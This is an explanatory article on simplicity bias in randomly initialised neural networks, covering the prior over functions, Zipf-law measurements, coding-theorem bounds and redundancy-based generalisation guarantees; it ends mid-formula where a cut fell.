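# Simplicity bias in the functions computed by randomly initialised neural networks

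## What is the prior over functions of a random network?

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, that turns an input such as a photograph into an output such as the label "cat". Training starts from random weights and changes them step by step until the network gives the right labels on a set of examples, the training set. Even before training, a network with random weights assigns a label to every input. If one draws the weights many times, some patterns of labels turn up far more often than others, and in many kinds of network the frequent patterns are simple, such as the same label for every input. Researchers call this tendency simplicity bias. Much of the interest in it comes from the idea that it might explain why trained networks generalise, meaning that they also give correct labels on inputs outside the training set.

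### Why generalisation is a puzzle

Classical statistical learning theory explains success on new data by limits on what a model can express. If a model that can fit only a few patterns fits the training data, it has probably found a real pattern. A model flexible enough to fit anything would fit the training data whether or not it had found one. Modern networks often have far more weights than training examples, so this theory gives no reason to expect them to do well on new data, unless the usual training methods reach only a modest part of the functions the weights can express.

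*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) tested whether a network that generalises well can also fit random labels. The experiment used CIFAR10, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, and replaced the training labels with random ones. The networks were trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which takes small steps that each reduce the error on a batch of examples. A network with 1,649,402 parameters reached 100% accuracy on the random training labels and 9.78% on test images, about what guessing among ten classes gives. With the true labels and the same settings, it again reached 100% in training but scored 85.75% on test images. Adding weight decay and random cropping of the images, two common ways to reduce overfitting, raised that score to about 89%, so they account for little of the gap between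 the two test scores.

The network and training method are the same in both runs, so their properties alone cannot explain why one run generalised and the other did not. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, point out that if SGD could reach only a small class of functions, it would have failed to fit the random labels and made errors in training. The classical theorems remain true, but their premise of a small class fails here. The question is still open ten years after the experiment. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, start from the same result and report a broad belief that modern training somehow confines networks to "simple" functions.

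*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) uses a counting argument to show that some preference of this kind must exist. Suppose there are n possible inputs with two possible labels each, and the training set fixes the labels of m of them. Then 2^(n−m) complete labellings agree with the training set, and at any unseen input exactly half of them give 1 and half give 0. A learner that treats all these labellings as equally likely therefore gives each label a probability of one half at every unseen input, however much training data it has. To do better than chance, a learner must prefer some fitting labellings to others, and the training data cannot supply that preference.

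### From weights to functions

The preference may come from the network itself, before any training. To make this precise, researchers fix a finite set of inputs, such as the training images together with some test images, and define a function as the list of labels that a network gives to those inputs. Two weight settings that produce the same list express the same function, even if they would give different labels to an input outside the set. This definition is coarser than the usual mathematical one, but it leaves finitely many functions, so one can estimate the probability of each.

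Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, named the mapping from a network's weights to the function it computes the parameter-function map. Many settings of the weights give the same function. For example, doubling every weight that feeds the output unit doubles the output without changing its sign, and the label depends only on the sign.

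The prior over functions, P(f), is the probability that a network with randomly drawn weights computes the function f. In symbols, with θ for a setting of all the weights, M for the parameter-function map and p(θ) for the distribution from which the weights come:

P(f) = ∫ 1[M(θ) = f] p(θ) dθ

The bracket equals 1 where the weights θ express f and 0 elsewhere, so the integral is the probability that randomly drawn weights express f. One can estimate it by drawing weights many times and calculating the fraction of draws that express f. The prior depends on both the architecture and the weight distribution.

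### An example by hand

A perceptron is a network with a single unit. Suppose it has two inputs, x1 and x2, each 0 or 1, two weights, w1 and w2, and no threshold term. It outputs 1 when w1·x1 + w2·x2 is greater than zero and 0 otherwise. Both weights are drawn independently from the same bell curve centred on zero. There are four possible inputs, so there are 2^4 = 16 functions from inputs to outputs. The signs of the weights, and in some cases their relative size, determine which one the perceptron computes.

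| Weights drawn | Output on 00, 01, 10, 11 | Function | P(f) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both negative | 0, 0, 0, 0 | Always 0 | 1/4 |
| Both positive | 0, 1, 1, 1 | OR | 1/4 |
| w1 positive, w2 negative, w1 larger in size | 0, 0, 1, 1 | Copy x1 | 1/8 |
| w1 positive, w2 negative, w2 larger in size | 0, 0, 1, 0 | x1 and not x2 | 1/8 |
| w1 negative, w2 positive, w2 larger in size | 0, 1, 0, 1 | Copy x2 | 1/8 |
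| w1 negative, w2 positive, w1 larger in size | 0, 1, 0, 0 | x2 and not x1 | 1/8 |

The remaining ten functions have probability zero. Eight of them output 1 on the input 00, where the weighted sum is always zero. The other two are AND, which would need two non-positive weights with a positive sum, and XOR (1 when exactly one input is 1), which would need two positive weights with a non-positive sum. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019) also split each draw into signs and sizes to prove a theorem about perceptrons with any number of inputs, in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*.

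So a completely symmetric way of drawing weights gives a lopsided distribution over functions. Simplicity alone doesn't determine how often a function appears, since AND is as easy to describe as OR, yet OR comes up a quarter of the time and AND never does. The prior depends on how the network is wired, and any match with simplicity has to be measured or proved.

Many of the detailed measurements come from a larger system of the same kind, whose inputs are strings of seven bits. There are 2^7 = 128 such strings, so a function's truth table has 128 rows, and there are 2^128 possible functions, about 3.4 × 10^38. Valle Pérez and colleagues used a network with two hidden layers of 40 units each, about 2,000 weights in total, and checked that, unlike the perceptron, it can express almost all of these functions. If all functions were equally likely, each would have a probability of about 3 × 10^-39,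 and even ten billion random draws would almost certainly not produce the same function twice. A function that appears repeatedly in a sample of that size is therefore evidence of a strong bias.

### What "simple" means

The usual theoretical measure of complexity is Kolmogorov complexity, K(f), the length of the shortest computer program that outputs f. *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution*, a study of biological forms, gives the example of the 1,000-digit string 010101…, which can be produced by the 21-character program `print "01" 500 times`. For a string of 1,000 coin tosses, the program almost always has to contain more or less the whole string. A function on seven-bit inputs can be written as a string by listing its 128 outputs in a fixed order. "Always 0" then has a very short program, and so does "copy the first bit", which is 64 zeros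 followed by 64 ones.

Simple functions are rare. There are fewer than 2^118 programs shorter than 118 bits, so fewer than one in a thousand of the 2^128 truth tables can have a program that short. A truth table chosen uniformly at random is almost certainly close to incompressible.

*Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs* (Dingle, Camargo and Louis, 2018) describes two well-known drawbacks of Kolmogorov complexity (K). First, the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. Changing the language alters this length by at most a constant that is the same for all strings, which is negligible for very long strings but may not be for a string of 128 bits. Second, no general procedure can compute K, because some candidate programs run forever and there is no sure way to tell which. Experiments therefore use computable substitutes, typically based on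 file compression.

### How data turn the prior into predictions

Suppose now that there is a training set S. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each function once S is known:

P(f | S) = P(S | f) P(f) / P(S)

When the training labels contain no errors, the likelihood P(S | f) is 1 if f gives every training input its correct label and 0 otherwise. Bayes' rule then produces the posterior by removing the functions that do not fit and rescaling the probabilities of the rest so that they sum to one. Rescaling does not change the relative probabilities of the functions that fit, so these depend only on the prior. If f and g both fit and f was ten times as probable as g under the prior, it is also ten times as probable under the posterior.

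The scaling factor P(S) is the marginal likelihood, the sum of P(f) over all functions that fit the training set. It is also the probability that a network with random weights labels every training example correctly.

In the perceptron example, suppose the training set contains only the input 11, with label 1. Three of the six possible functions fit: OR, copy x1 and copy x2. Their prior probabilities add up to P(S) = 1/2, so their posterior probabilities are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. OR and copy x2 output 1 on the unseen input 01, so the probability of a 1 there is 3/4, compared with 1/2 under a uniform prior over all sixteen functions. The perceptron's prior therefore improves the prediction if the real rule is OR, but makes it worse if the real rule is AND.

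*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) describes a simple but inefficient way to sample from the posterior, which is to draw weights at random and keep only the draws that fit the training set. Each success takes 1/P(S) draws on average, or two in the example. For a seven-bit function with 64 of its 128 rows in the training set, a uniform prior would require an average of 2^64 draws, about 1.8 × 10^19. A biased prior can require far fewer if it favours the target function, as *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) points out for simple targets.

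For sets of images the probabilities are usually far too small to estimate by counting, so researchers use a theorem about very wide networks. If the inputs and depth stay fixed while the hidden layers grow wider without limit, the raw outputs of a random network on those inputs, before rounding to labels, approach a joint Gaussian distribution with mean zero. Its covariance, called the kernel, measures how closely the outputs on any two inputs vary together, and one can calculate it layer by layer from the depth, the nonlinearity of the units and the variances of the weights and biases. Radford Neal found this Gaussian process limit in the 1990s for networks with one hidden layer. *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (Lee, Bahri and colleagues, 2017) and *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* (Matthews, Rowland and colleagues, 2018) extended it to deep networks.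 *Random Neural Networks in the Infinite Width Limit as Gaussian Processes* (Hanin, 2021) proved it for weights from almost any distribution with mean zero, finite moments and a variance inversely proportional to the layer width. With two classes, P(f) in this limit is the probability that a Gaussian vector has the pattern of signs that matches f. Good numerical approximations exist for this probability, which is itself only an approximation to P(f) for networks of finite width.

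### The claims to test

The argument from simplicity bias to generalisation, which Valle Pérez and colleagues put forward in 2018, has this form:

1. The prior over functions of a random network favours simple functions.
2. Training roughly follows the prior: among the functions that fit the training set, SGD finds each one about as often as the posterior would.
3. The real targets on which people train networks are simple.
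4. Therefore trained networks generalise.

"Favours" must mean a steep bias, because complex functions vastly outnumber simple ones. Under a mild bias, each simple function would be more probable than each complex one, but a random network would still nearly always compute a complex function.

Training need not follow the prior, because nobody trains networks by drawing random parameters until some fit the data. Valle Pérez and colleagues informally assumed that it does, saying that SGD "samples the zero-error region close to uniformly". The 2020 paper on SGD as a Bayesian sampler treated this as an empirical question. If SGD and random sampling pick very different functions, the training method is itself an important source of bias, but if they largely agree, most of the bias was there before training.

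Sterkenburg and colleagues single out the claim about real targets. They know of no theorem that ties the simplicity of an individual function to good generalisation in the way classical theory ties generalisation to the size of a class. The argument therefore needs a substantive assumption about the world, or about how people assemble data sets, and in their view the label "Occam's razor" tends to hide this. The perceptron whose prior favours OR when the target is AND is a small example of what happens when the assumption fails.

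Even if every step holds, the conclusion is limited in scope. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) offer the argument to explain why networks with so much capacity generalise at all, which they separate from the question of how to make a network that already generalises do better. In the CIFAR10 experiments of Zhang and colleagues, a plain fully connected network trained on the true labels scored 52% on test images, against 86% for the network described above and 10% for guessing. The argument is meant to explain why both networks scored so far above 10%, and it could do that even if much of the difference between 52% and 86% has other causes.

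## How unequal are the probabilities when weights are drawn at random?

Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated the prior over functions of the seven-bit network described above by direct counting. Its hidden units are ReLUs, which output their weighted sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The researchers sampled the weights 10^10 times from one distribution and 10^7 times from each of several others.

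If all 2^128 functions were equally likely, the chance of any repeat among ten billion draws (about 5 × 10^19 pairs) would be about 1.5 × 10^-19. In the actual samples, some functions appeared once and others made up a noticeable share of all draws, so the frequencies covered as many powers of ten as the sample size allows.

The weights were drawn from normal and uniform distributions with several variances, and the choice had very little effect on the result. This is partly due to the ReLU units. If a ReLU network has no threshold terms, multiplying all its weights by the same positive number rescales the output without changing any label. With threshold terms, this symmetry is no longer exact, so the insensitivity is still an empirical finding. In their 2025 study of the same seven-bit system, Mingard and colleagues again found that the bias of ReLU networks barely changes with the scale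 of the weights. Networks of tanh units, whose outputs level off at −1 and 1, lose some of their bias as the weights grow.

### A power law with nothing to fit

To see the shape of the distribution, Valle Pérez and colleagues ranked the functions from most to least frequent and plotted probability against rank. The curve closely followed Zipf's law, a pattern best known from word counts, in which the second most common item is half as common as the first, the third a third as common, and so on. For the function at rank r the law gives

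P(r) = 1 / (r ln N)

where N = 2^128 is the number of possible functions. Nothing in this formula was adjusted to fit the data. The sum of 1/r over all N ranks is approximately ln N, so dividing by ln N, which is about 88.7, makes the probabilities add up to one.

| Rank | Probability by Zipf's law | Expected appearances in 10^10 draws |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 × 10^-2 | 110 million |
| 10^6 | 1.1 × 10^-8 | 110 |
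| 10^8 | 1.1 × 10^-10 | 1 |
| 10^20 | 1.1 × 10^-22 | 10^-12 |
| 3.4 × 10^38 (last) | 3.3 × 10^-41 | 3 × 10^-31 |

The experiment can check only the upper part of this table, because the smallest nonzero frequency that can be measured with 10^10 draws is 10^-10. The measured probabilities therefore span at most ten orders of magnitude. Valle Pérez and colleagues took the good fit as a sign that the law holds over the whole range, and so estimated that P(f) varies by 39 orders of magnitude. Most of that range is extrapolated along a straight line on a logarithmic plot.

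The counts alone support part of the extrapolation, though, because they imply an enormous gap between the frequent functions and a typical one. The probabilities of all 2^128 functions must add up to one, so their average is 2^-128, and at most half of the functions can have more than twice the average. At least half therefore have a probability below 6 × 10^-39, whatever the shape of the curve. A function that appears ten times in 10^10 draws has an estimated probability of 10^-9, about 10^29 times the average.

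The arithmetic gives the range of the probabilities but not the shape of the curve in between, and the shape matters more for generalisation. A network that computed "always 0" half the time and otherwise picked a function uniformly at random would also have probabilities spanning 38 orders of magnitude. But it would be useless for learning anything except "always 0", because once the training set contained a single 1, all the remaining functions would be equally likely. The measured curve rules out this case, because probability declines gradually over many millions of functions. But a training set of 64 rows leaves 2^64 functions that fit, and nearly all of these have probabilities far too low for the experiment to detect.

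In their 2019 paper on perceptrons, Mingard and colleagues tested the law on other networks with seven inputs, using 10^8 draws for each. A network with one hidden layer of 64 units followed the same formula at the larger ranks, again with no fitted parameters. This network has 577 weights and thresholds, compared with 2,001 in the original one. The result agrees with Valle Pérez and colleagues' prediction that adding weights should not change the curve much once a network can express every function, because the formula contains the number of functions but not the number of weights.

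The perceptron offers a better test of the extrapolation, because mathematicians know exactly how many functions it can express. With seven inputs and a threshold term, it can express about 8.4 billion. Its rank curve was also close to a straight line on a logarithmic plot, but with a slope of −0.85 instead of the simple formula's −1. Mingard and colleagues extended the fitted line until the probabilities added up to one, which gave 7.63 billion functions, 91% of the true number. The agreement is encouraging but partly luck, because the calculation is very sensitive to the slope. A slope of −0.84 with the same starting point would give only about a third as many functions.

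A five-input perceptron can compute so few functions that sampling can find all of them, and its curve departed from the power law among the rarest ones. Mingard and colleagues expected some discrepancy in the larger seven-bit network too. The extrapolation for that network covers almost thirty further orders of magnitude, so its figures for the rarest functions are best read as a rough guide.

### Are the frequent functions simple?

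The rank curve would look the same if the network favoured an arbitrary set of complicated functions, so a steep curve does not show a preference for simplicity on its own. Valle Pérez and colleagues therefore used a sample of 10^8 draws to plot each function's probability against its Lempel-Ziv complexity, which counts the distinct patterns that a compression algorithm finds in the string of 128 labels.

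All the functions with high probability had low complexity. As complexity rose, the highest probability found at each level fell roughly exponentially, in line with an upper bound from algorithmic information theory. The bound allows simple functions to be rare but excludes functions that are both complex and frequent. Samples of 10^7 draws from two other weight distributions gave similar results.

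The plot leaves out every function that appeared only once, because a single appearance is too little to estimate a function's probability from. A function with a true probability of 10^-20 will almost certainly not appear in 10^8 draws, but there are vast numbers of equally rare functions, and some of them will. Each one that appears gets an estimated probability of 10^-8, which is a trillion times too high. Valle Pérez and colleagues compared samples of 10^6, 10^7 and 10^8 draws and found that this distortion appeared at the bottom of each plot and moved down as the sample grew.

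Removing these points is reasonable, but it discards much of the sample. Under Zipf's law, the functions expected to appear at least once in 10^8 draws account for only about 16% of the total probability. About five in six draws therefore produce rarer functions, most of which appear only once. The plot is good evidence that the frequent functions are simple, but much weaker evidence of how complex a typical random network's function is, which also depends on how many functions there are at each level of complexity.

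### From bit strings to images

With two classes, 1,000 images have 2^1000 possible labellings, or about 10^301, which is far too many to estimate their probabilities by counting how often each one appears. Valle Pérez and colleagues took 1,000 images from CIFAR10 and drew 250 random settings of the weights of a four-layer convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in an image. They recorded the labelling each setting produced, then calculated the probability of each recorded labelling from the Gaussian process that describes an infinitely wide network of the same design.

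They measured complexity by the critical sample ratio, the share of images that have a close neighbour with a different label. Simpler labellings had higher probabilities, and the correlation was strong. This extends the pattern to a much larger network and to natural images, but the evidence is weaker than the counts for bit strings because only the labellings came from a finite network. Their probabilities came from a theory of infinitely wide networks, so the result depends on how well that theory describes networks of ordinary width.

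To test this, Valle Pérez and colleagues again counted how often each labelling appeared, this time for ten images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. With two classes, ten images have only 2^10 = 1,024 possible labellings. The researchers drew 10^7 labellings from a network with two hidden layers of 784 ReLU units, and another 10^7 from the corresponding Gaussian process. The frequencies agreed extremely well for labellings that appeared in both samples. The comparison left out the others, so it did not test agreement for the rarest labellings.

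The test conditions also favoured the theory, because the layers were 784 units wide and there were only ten images. Discrepancies too small to show up with ten images could add up across a thousand images, and we can't check this by direct counting.

Approximating the Gaussian-process probabilities numerically adds its own error. Valle Pérez and colleagues tried two standard methods. On the ten images, both correlated with the counted frequencies, although the one they preferred seemed to overestimate probabilities. On sets of 1,000 inputs, the two methods' log probabilities differed by less than about 10%. For a labelling with a probability of 10^-100, a 10% difference in the logarithm changes the probability by a factor of ten billion. These calculations can rank labellings whose probabilities differ hugely, but they are much less reliable when the probabilities are similar.

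### Reaching rarer networks

Recent studies of larger networks have mostly replaced simple counting with methods designed for very rare events. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimated the probability that random initial weights would already behave like a particular trained model. For Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million weights, their estimate was about one in 10^360,000,000.

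Scherlis and Belrose's method starts at the trained weights and moves in a random direction until the model's predictions have changed by more than a small threshold. Repeating this in many directions gives an estimate of the volume of the surrounding region, weighted by the distribution of initial weights. The volume depends on the distance raised to the power of the number of weights, so with 31 million weights, a direction in which one can go 1% further counts about 10^134,000 times as much. A few unusually long directions therefore dominate the total, and a random sample almost never finds them. They report that this estimate is typically too small by millions of orders of magnitude. They improved it by using the curvature around the trained weights to sample flatter directions more often.

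The improved figure is still more likely to be too low than too high. It also covers only one region of weight space, although other regions contain equivalent networks. For example, swapping two hidden units together with all their connections changes the weights but not the function. The figure therefore can't be placed on the seven-bit network's rank curve as a value of P(f), but it does show that randomly drawn weights are extremely unlikely to produce a trained language model.

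*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* uses a different method, borrowed from statistical physics. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko studied image classifiers with about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1. They grouped the possible networks by how many training images and how many test images each one labels correctly, then estimated the size of each group rather than counting individual functions.

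They used the Wang-Landau algorithm, which takes a random walk through weight space, usually flipping three to nine weights at a time. The algorithm keeps a running estimate of the size of every group. It always accepts a move to a group it estimates to be smaller, and accepts a move to a larger one with a probability equal to the ratio of the two estimated sizes. Each visit to a group raises the estimate for that group, which discourages further visits. Once the walk has visited all the groups about equally often, the algorithm repeats the process with smaller adjustments. Rare groups get as many visits as common ones, so their sizes can be estimated from the accumulated adjustments.

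In this way the three researchers could study random networks that correctly label up to 600 training images from ten classes, far more than they could have reached by drawing weights at random until a network fit. Among the networks that fit the whole training set, the number of networks fell rapidly on either side of one test accuracy, so a network drawn at random from this set would almost certainly have an accuracy close to it. The method merges all functions with the same training and test accuracy, so the researchers couldn't use it to tell whether the most common functions are simple.

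For some architectures, results can be proved instead of estimated by sampling. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves one for randomly initialised transformers, the type of network behind current language models. When the input strings are long enough, a random transformer almost certainly computes a function that has some inputs at which no single-bit change alters the output.

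## Why would simple functions fill more of weight space?

Researchers give two main explanations. One uses algorithmic information theory, which studies the length of the shortest program that produces a given object, to put an upper bound on the probability of complex functions. The other is that if a small part of a large network is enough to compute a function, the remaining weights can vary without changing the function. This puts a lower bound on the probability of functions that small networks can compute.

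### The coding theorem

Imagine feeding coin tosses, one bit at a time, into a universal computer, a machine that can run any program. Suppose that no valid program is the beginning of another, so it is always clear where a program ends. The tosses then spell out a given program of l bits with probability 2^(−l). The shortest program for an output x has K(x) bits, so x appears with a probability of at least 2^(−K(x)). Longer programs can also produce x, but Leonid Levin proved in the 1970s that they raise its probability by at most a constant factor. Together these facts make up the coding theorem:

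2^(−K(x)) ≤ P(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x) + c)

The constant c is the same for every x. Apart from that constant, an output whose shortest program is ten bits longer is about a thousand times rarer.

The theorem does not apply directly to neural networks. Its proof relies on properties of universal computers, which run forever on some programs, whereas every setting of a network's weights gives a function. Dingle and colleagues therefore derived a weaker version for ordinary computable maps. For a network, the inputs of the map are settings of the weights and its outputs are functions. The derivation turns a high probability into a short description:

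1. Write a program that goes through every possible setting of the weights, works out which function each one expresses, and lists the functions with their probabilities. It would take absurdly long to run, but the program itself is short, because it needs only the architecture and the allowed weights.
2. Give each function a binary codeword, with shorter codewords for more probable functions. A standard method, Shannon–Fano–Elias coding, gives f a codeword of about 1 − log2 P(f) bits. A function with probability 2^(−20) gets about 21 bits.
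3. The program and the codeword together identify f. Given the map, the shortest description of f therefore has at most −log2 P(f) bits plus a constant.

Rearranging the last line gives P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f | map) + c), where K(f | map) is the length of the shortest program for f when the map comes free. If the map has a short description of its own, K(f | map) is close to K(f). Dingle and colleagues then replaced K with a computable estimate K̃, such as Lempel-Ziv complexity, and put the unknown constants into two numbers, a and b:

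P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK̃(f) − b)

Both a and b depend on the map but not on f. One can estimate a by dividing log2 of the number of possible outputs by the largest K̃ among them. With the default b = 0, the upper bound for the most complex outputs then equals the average probability per output. A small sample gives a better estimate of b.

One of Dingle and colleagues' tests used RNA, a chain molecule with four kinds of letter that folds up as its letters pair off. There are about 1.3 × 10^33 sequences of 55 letters, but only about 10^13 folded shapes. They folded 20,000 random sequences on a computer, wrote each shape as a string of bits and estimated its probability. Their formula gave a slope of a = 0.32 without being fitted to those probabilities, and the resulting line closely followed the upper edge of the data. Half of all sequences fold into fewer than 0.1% of the shapes.

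### Does a neural network qualify?

The bound holds under five conditions. Valle Pérez and colleagues argued that networks meet them, and the table shows how their argument applies to the network with seven-bit inputs.

| Condition | The case for the network |
|---|---|
| The map has a short description | A program can read in the weights, fill in the architecture and evaluate every input. Its length grows only logarithmically with the number of input bits n, while a typical truth table takes 2^n bits |
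| There are many more inputs than outputs | At 32 bits each, 2,001 weights have about 2^64,000 settings, compared with 2^128 functions |
| There are many outputs | 2^128 functions |
| The map is nonlinear | The hidden units and the final step from output to label are nonlinear |
| Few outputs are pseudorandom, like the digits of π, which have a short program but look incompressible | In samples, no function had both a high probability and a high Lempel-Ziv complexity |

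Valle Pérez and colleagues call the last condition perhaps the least understood. Their evidence for it is the same pattern that the bound is supposed to explain, so it gives the condition little independent support.

The first condition is needed for bias to become simplicity bias, as Dingle and colleagues showed with a counterexample. They filled a 32 × 32 matrix with random entries of −1 and 1, multiplied it by random 32-bit strings, and turned each resulting number into a 0 or 1 according to its sign. Some outputs were far more frequent than others, but frequency was unrelated to complexity. The matrix takes 1,024 bits to describe and an output takes only 32, so the matrix can favour any pattern. When they instead built each row by shifting the one above it along by one place, simplicity bias appeared, but only if the first row was simple.

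This calculation resembles a layer of a neural network, but its matrix is fixed and its input is random. In the prior over functions, the weights are random, while the architecture and the inputs to be labelled are fixed. For the seven-bit network, the fixed part is simple, because a tiny program can list all 128 input strings. It isn't simple for a thousand CIFAR10 photographs, which take up about 25 million bits before compression, while a labelling of them takes up only 1,000. The derivation still works, but it limits a labelling's probability according to how complex the labelling is given the photographs. The labels produced by a rule such as "1 for bright pictures" could be very simple in that sense even if the list of them looks random.

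### What the bound leaves open

The bound doesn't show that there is any bias. Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge this, and Mingard and colleagues write that such arguments "presuppose bias". Even a uniform prior, which gives every truth table with 128 rows a probability of 2^(−128), satisfies the bound, because none of these tables has a Kolmogorov complexity much above 128 bits.

The upper bound also doesn't guarantee that simple functions are common, because it lacks the lower half of the coding theorem. In the two-input perceptron, AND has a short description and a probability of zero. But functions far below the bound can't hold much of the total probability. Since no program is the beginning of another, the values of 2^(−K(f)) over all functions add up to at most one, so functions whose probability is at least a thousand times smaller than 2^(−K(f)) have a combined probability of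 at most one in a thousand. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* gives a related reason, which is that outputs far below the bound come from unusually simple inputs, and most inputs are complex. A function drawn at random from the prior therefore usually lies near the bound on a logarithmic scale. This is true even of the uniform prior, so evidence of bias has to come from the spread of the measured probabilities, not from their closeness to the bound.

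The constants are a more serious problem for small systems. As Mingard and colleagues point out, the proof covers only true Kolmogorov complexity, and only when K(f) is large. A program that simulates a network and runs through all its weights could easily be longer than 128 bits, and then the rigorous bound does not constrain the seven-bit network. The bound works well for that network when Lempel-Ziv complexity replaces K(f), but nobody has fully explained why.

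The bound also barely depends on architecture, which enters only through a and b. Switching from ReLU to tanh units, or making the weights larger, barely changes the length of the program that describes the map. Yet the tanh version of the seven-bit network loses some of its bias as its weights grow. The bound is almost the same for both networks, so it can't explain that difference. *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems* treats the question of which systems show simplicity bias as open.

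Some researchers go further and treat networks as approximations to the distribution in the coding theorem, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s as a basis for universal prediction. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, doubts that this description is very informative, because any computable prediction method counts as an approximation under some choice of universal computer and limits on its running time. Changing the computer can also change the probability of a single fixed string by any factor.

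### Free weights and silent units

The redundancy argument is based on how few weights are needed to fix a function. Suppose each weight has 16 equally likely values, and setting 20 of the weights to particular values makes the network compute the function f whatever the others are. A random draw gets those 20 right with probability 16^(−20) = 2^(−80), so P(f) is at least 2^(−80). There are 2^128 possible truth tables with 128 rows, so their average probability is 2^(−128), and f is at least 280 trillion times as probable as the average function. Unlike the coding bound, this shows that a bias exists.

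*How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel et al., 2024) illustrates the principle with a toy programming language. Every program is a string of the same length, and the computer ignores whatever comes after the first "END". If a program is complete after 30 bits, the remaining bits can be anything, so a uniformly random string encodes that program with probability at least 2^(−30), however long the strings are. The same counting argument gives the lower bound in the coding theorem. Short programs would lose this advantage if one drew uniformly from the distinct programs, each cut off at its "END". The bias towards simple functions therefore depends on how the parameters encode functions, and having many parameters is not enough to produce it.

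In a real network, a spare hidden unit with random incoming weights still produces output, which disturbs the next layer unless the unit's outgoing weights are zero. For example, a network with seven inputs, one hidden layer of 40 units and no thresholds might compute a function that needs only two hidden units. A random draw gives this function if 54 weights have the right values: the 14 into those two units and all 40 out of the hidden layer, 38 of which must be zero. If each weight is −1, 0 or 1, the probability is at least 3^(−54), or about 2^(−86), which is far above the average of 2^(−128). With four-bit weights, this lower bound falls to 2^(−216), which is too small to show that the function is more likely than average.

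The true probability may be much higher, because only the sign of the output matters and spare units can contribute to the output as long as they don't flip a label. Bias can also arise without spare units. The two-input perceptron has none, and it still computes "always 0" a quarter of the time.

### A guarantee for narrow teachers

Buzaglo and colleagues used the redundancy count to prove a theorem about test error. In their setup, a small network, the teacher, produces the labels. A large network, the student, redraws its random weights until it fits the training set, a method known as guess-and-check sampling. Let p be the probability that a single draw agrees with the teacher on essentially all inputs.

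Such a draw turns up after 1/p attempts on average, and it fits any training set the teacher has labelled, so the search has stopped by then. In effect, the student picks from about 1/p networks, all drawn without looking at the data. A network whose error rate is above ε labels N independent examples correctly with a probability of at most (1 − ε)^N, which is less than e^(−εN). The chance that any of the 1/p networks is that bad and still fits is therefore at most about e^(−εN)/p. In the exact version, for small p and δ, the student's error is below ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ if

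N > [ln(1/p) + 3 ln(2/δ)] / ε

The size of the student matters only through p. Suppose that student and teacher have the same depth, that every weight and threshold is drawn uniformly from the same Q values, one of which is zero, and that a hidden unit gives zero when its input is zero. Write d_l for the width of the student's layer l and d*_l for the teacher's. For an ordinary fully connected network,

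ln(1/p) ≤ ln Q × Σ d*_l (d_(l−1) + 1)

Each unit that copies a teacher unit needs the right threshold and the right value for every incoming weight, including zero for each weight from a spare unit. The weights into the spare units can take any value. If each unit also has a scale factor that multiplies its weighted input, as in many practical designs, setting a spare unit's scale and threshold to zero silences it. The sum then becomes Σ (d*_l d*_(l−1) + 2d_l), which grows only linearly with the student's width.

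To see the size of the effect, suppose the student and teacher networks both have 100 inputs and three hidden layers, with 1,000 units per layer in the student and 10 in the teacher. Each parameter has 16 possible values, and we want an error below 10% with 95% confidence.

| What a matching draw must get right | Parameters | Training examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole student | 2,104,001 | 58 million |
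| Teacher and silencing, ordinary student | 22,031 | 610,000 |
| Teacher and silencing, student with scale factors | 7,212 | 200,000 |
| The teacher alone | 1,241 | 34,000 |

The saving is large, but it depends on a narrow teacher existing. Buzaglo and colleagues calculated how narrow the teacher would have to be for ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs. For the bound to match the 30% test error of ResNet18, a common image classifier, the teacher could have only an eighth as many channels per layer as ResNet18, or about 241,000 parameters. Nobody knows whether such a teacher exists, and finding out would be hard because small networks are much harder to train to a perfect fit. The theorem also covers only two classes, whereas ImageNet has a thousand, so the figure is a rough illustration.

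The requirement that the weights take a limited set of values is less restrictive, since computers store numbers with finite precision. For networks with one hidden layer, Buzaglo and colleagues also proved a version with continuous weights, which requires the training examples to be at least a minimum distance from the teacher's decision boundaries. For generic data, they found that this distance was close to the limit of numerical precision, so the continuous version had no advantage over the discrete one.

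Later work relaxes other assumptions. *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (2024) allows some of the teacher's labels to be wrong. Random networks that fit all the labels, including the wrong ones, then do worse than the teacher, but their errors stay limited. *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* (2025) also samples networks at random from the weights that fit the data perfectly, and bases its analysis on the set of weights equivalent to the teacher.

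### Random construction

Berchenko (2024), in *Simplicity Bias in Overparameterized Machine Learning*, makes a similar argument without a neural network. Someone who builds a function from random parts is not choosing uniformly among functions, even if every part is a uniform choice. Berchenko's example is a large random tree of AND and OR gates whose leaves are input bits or their negations. If the smallest tree for f has L gates and there are n input bits, a random tree computes f with a probability of at least

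(1/4) × (1/(8n))^L

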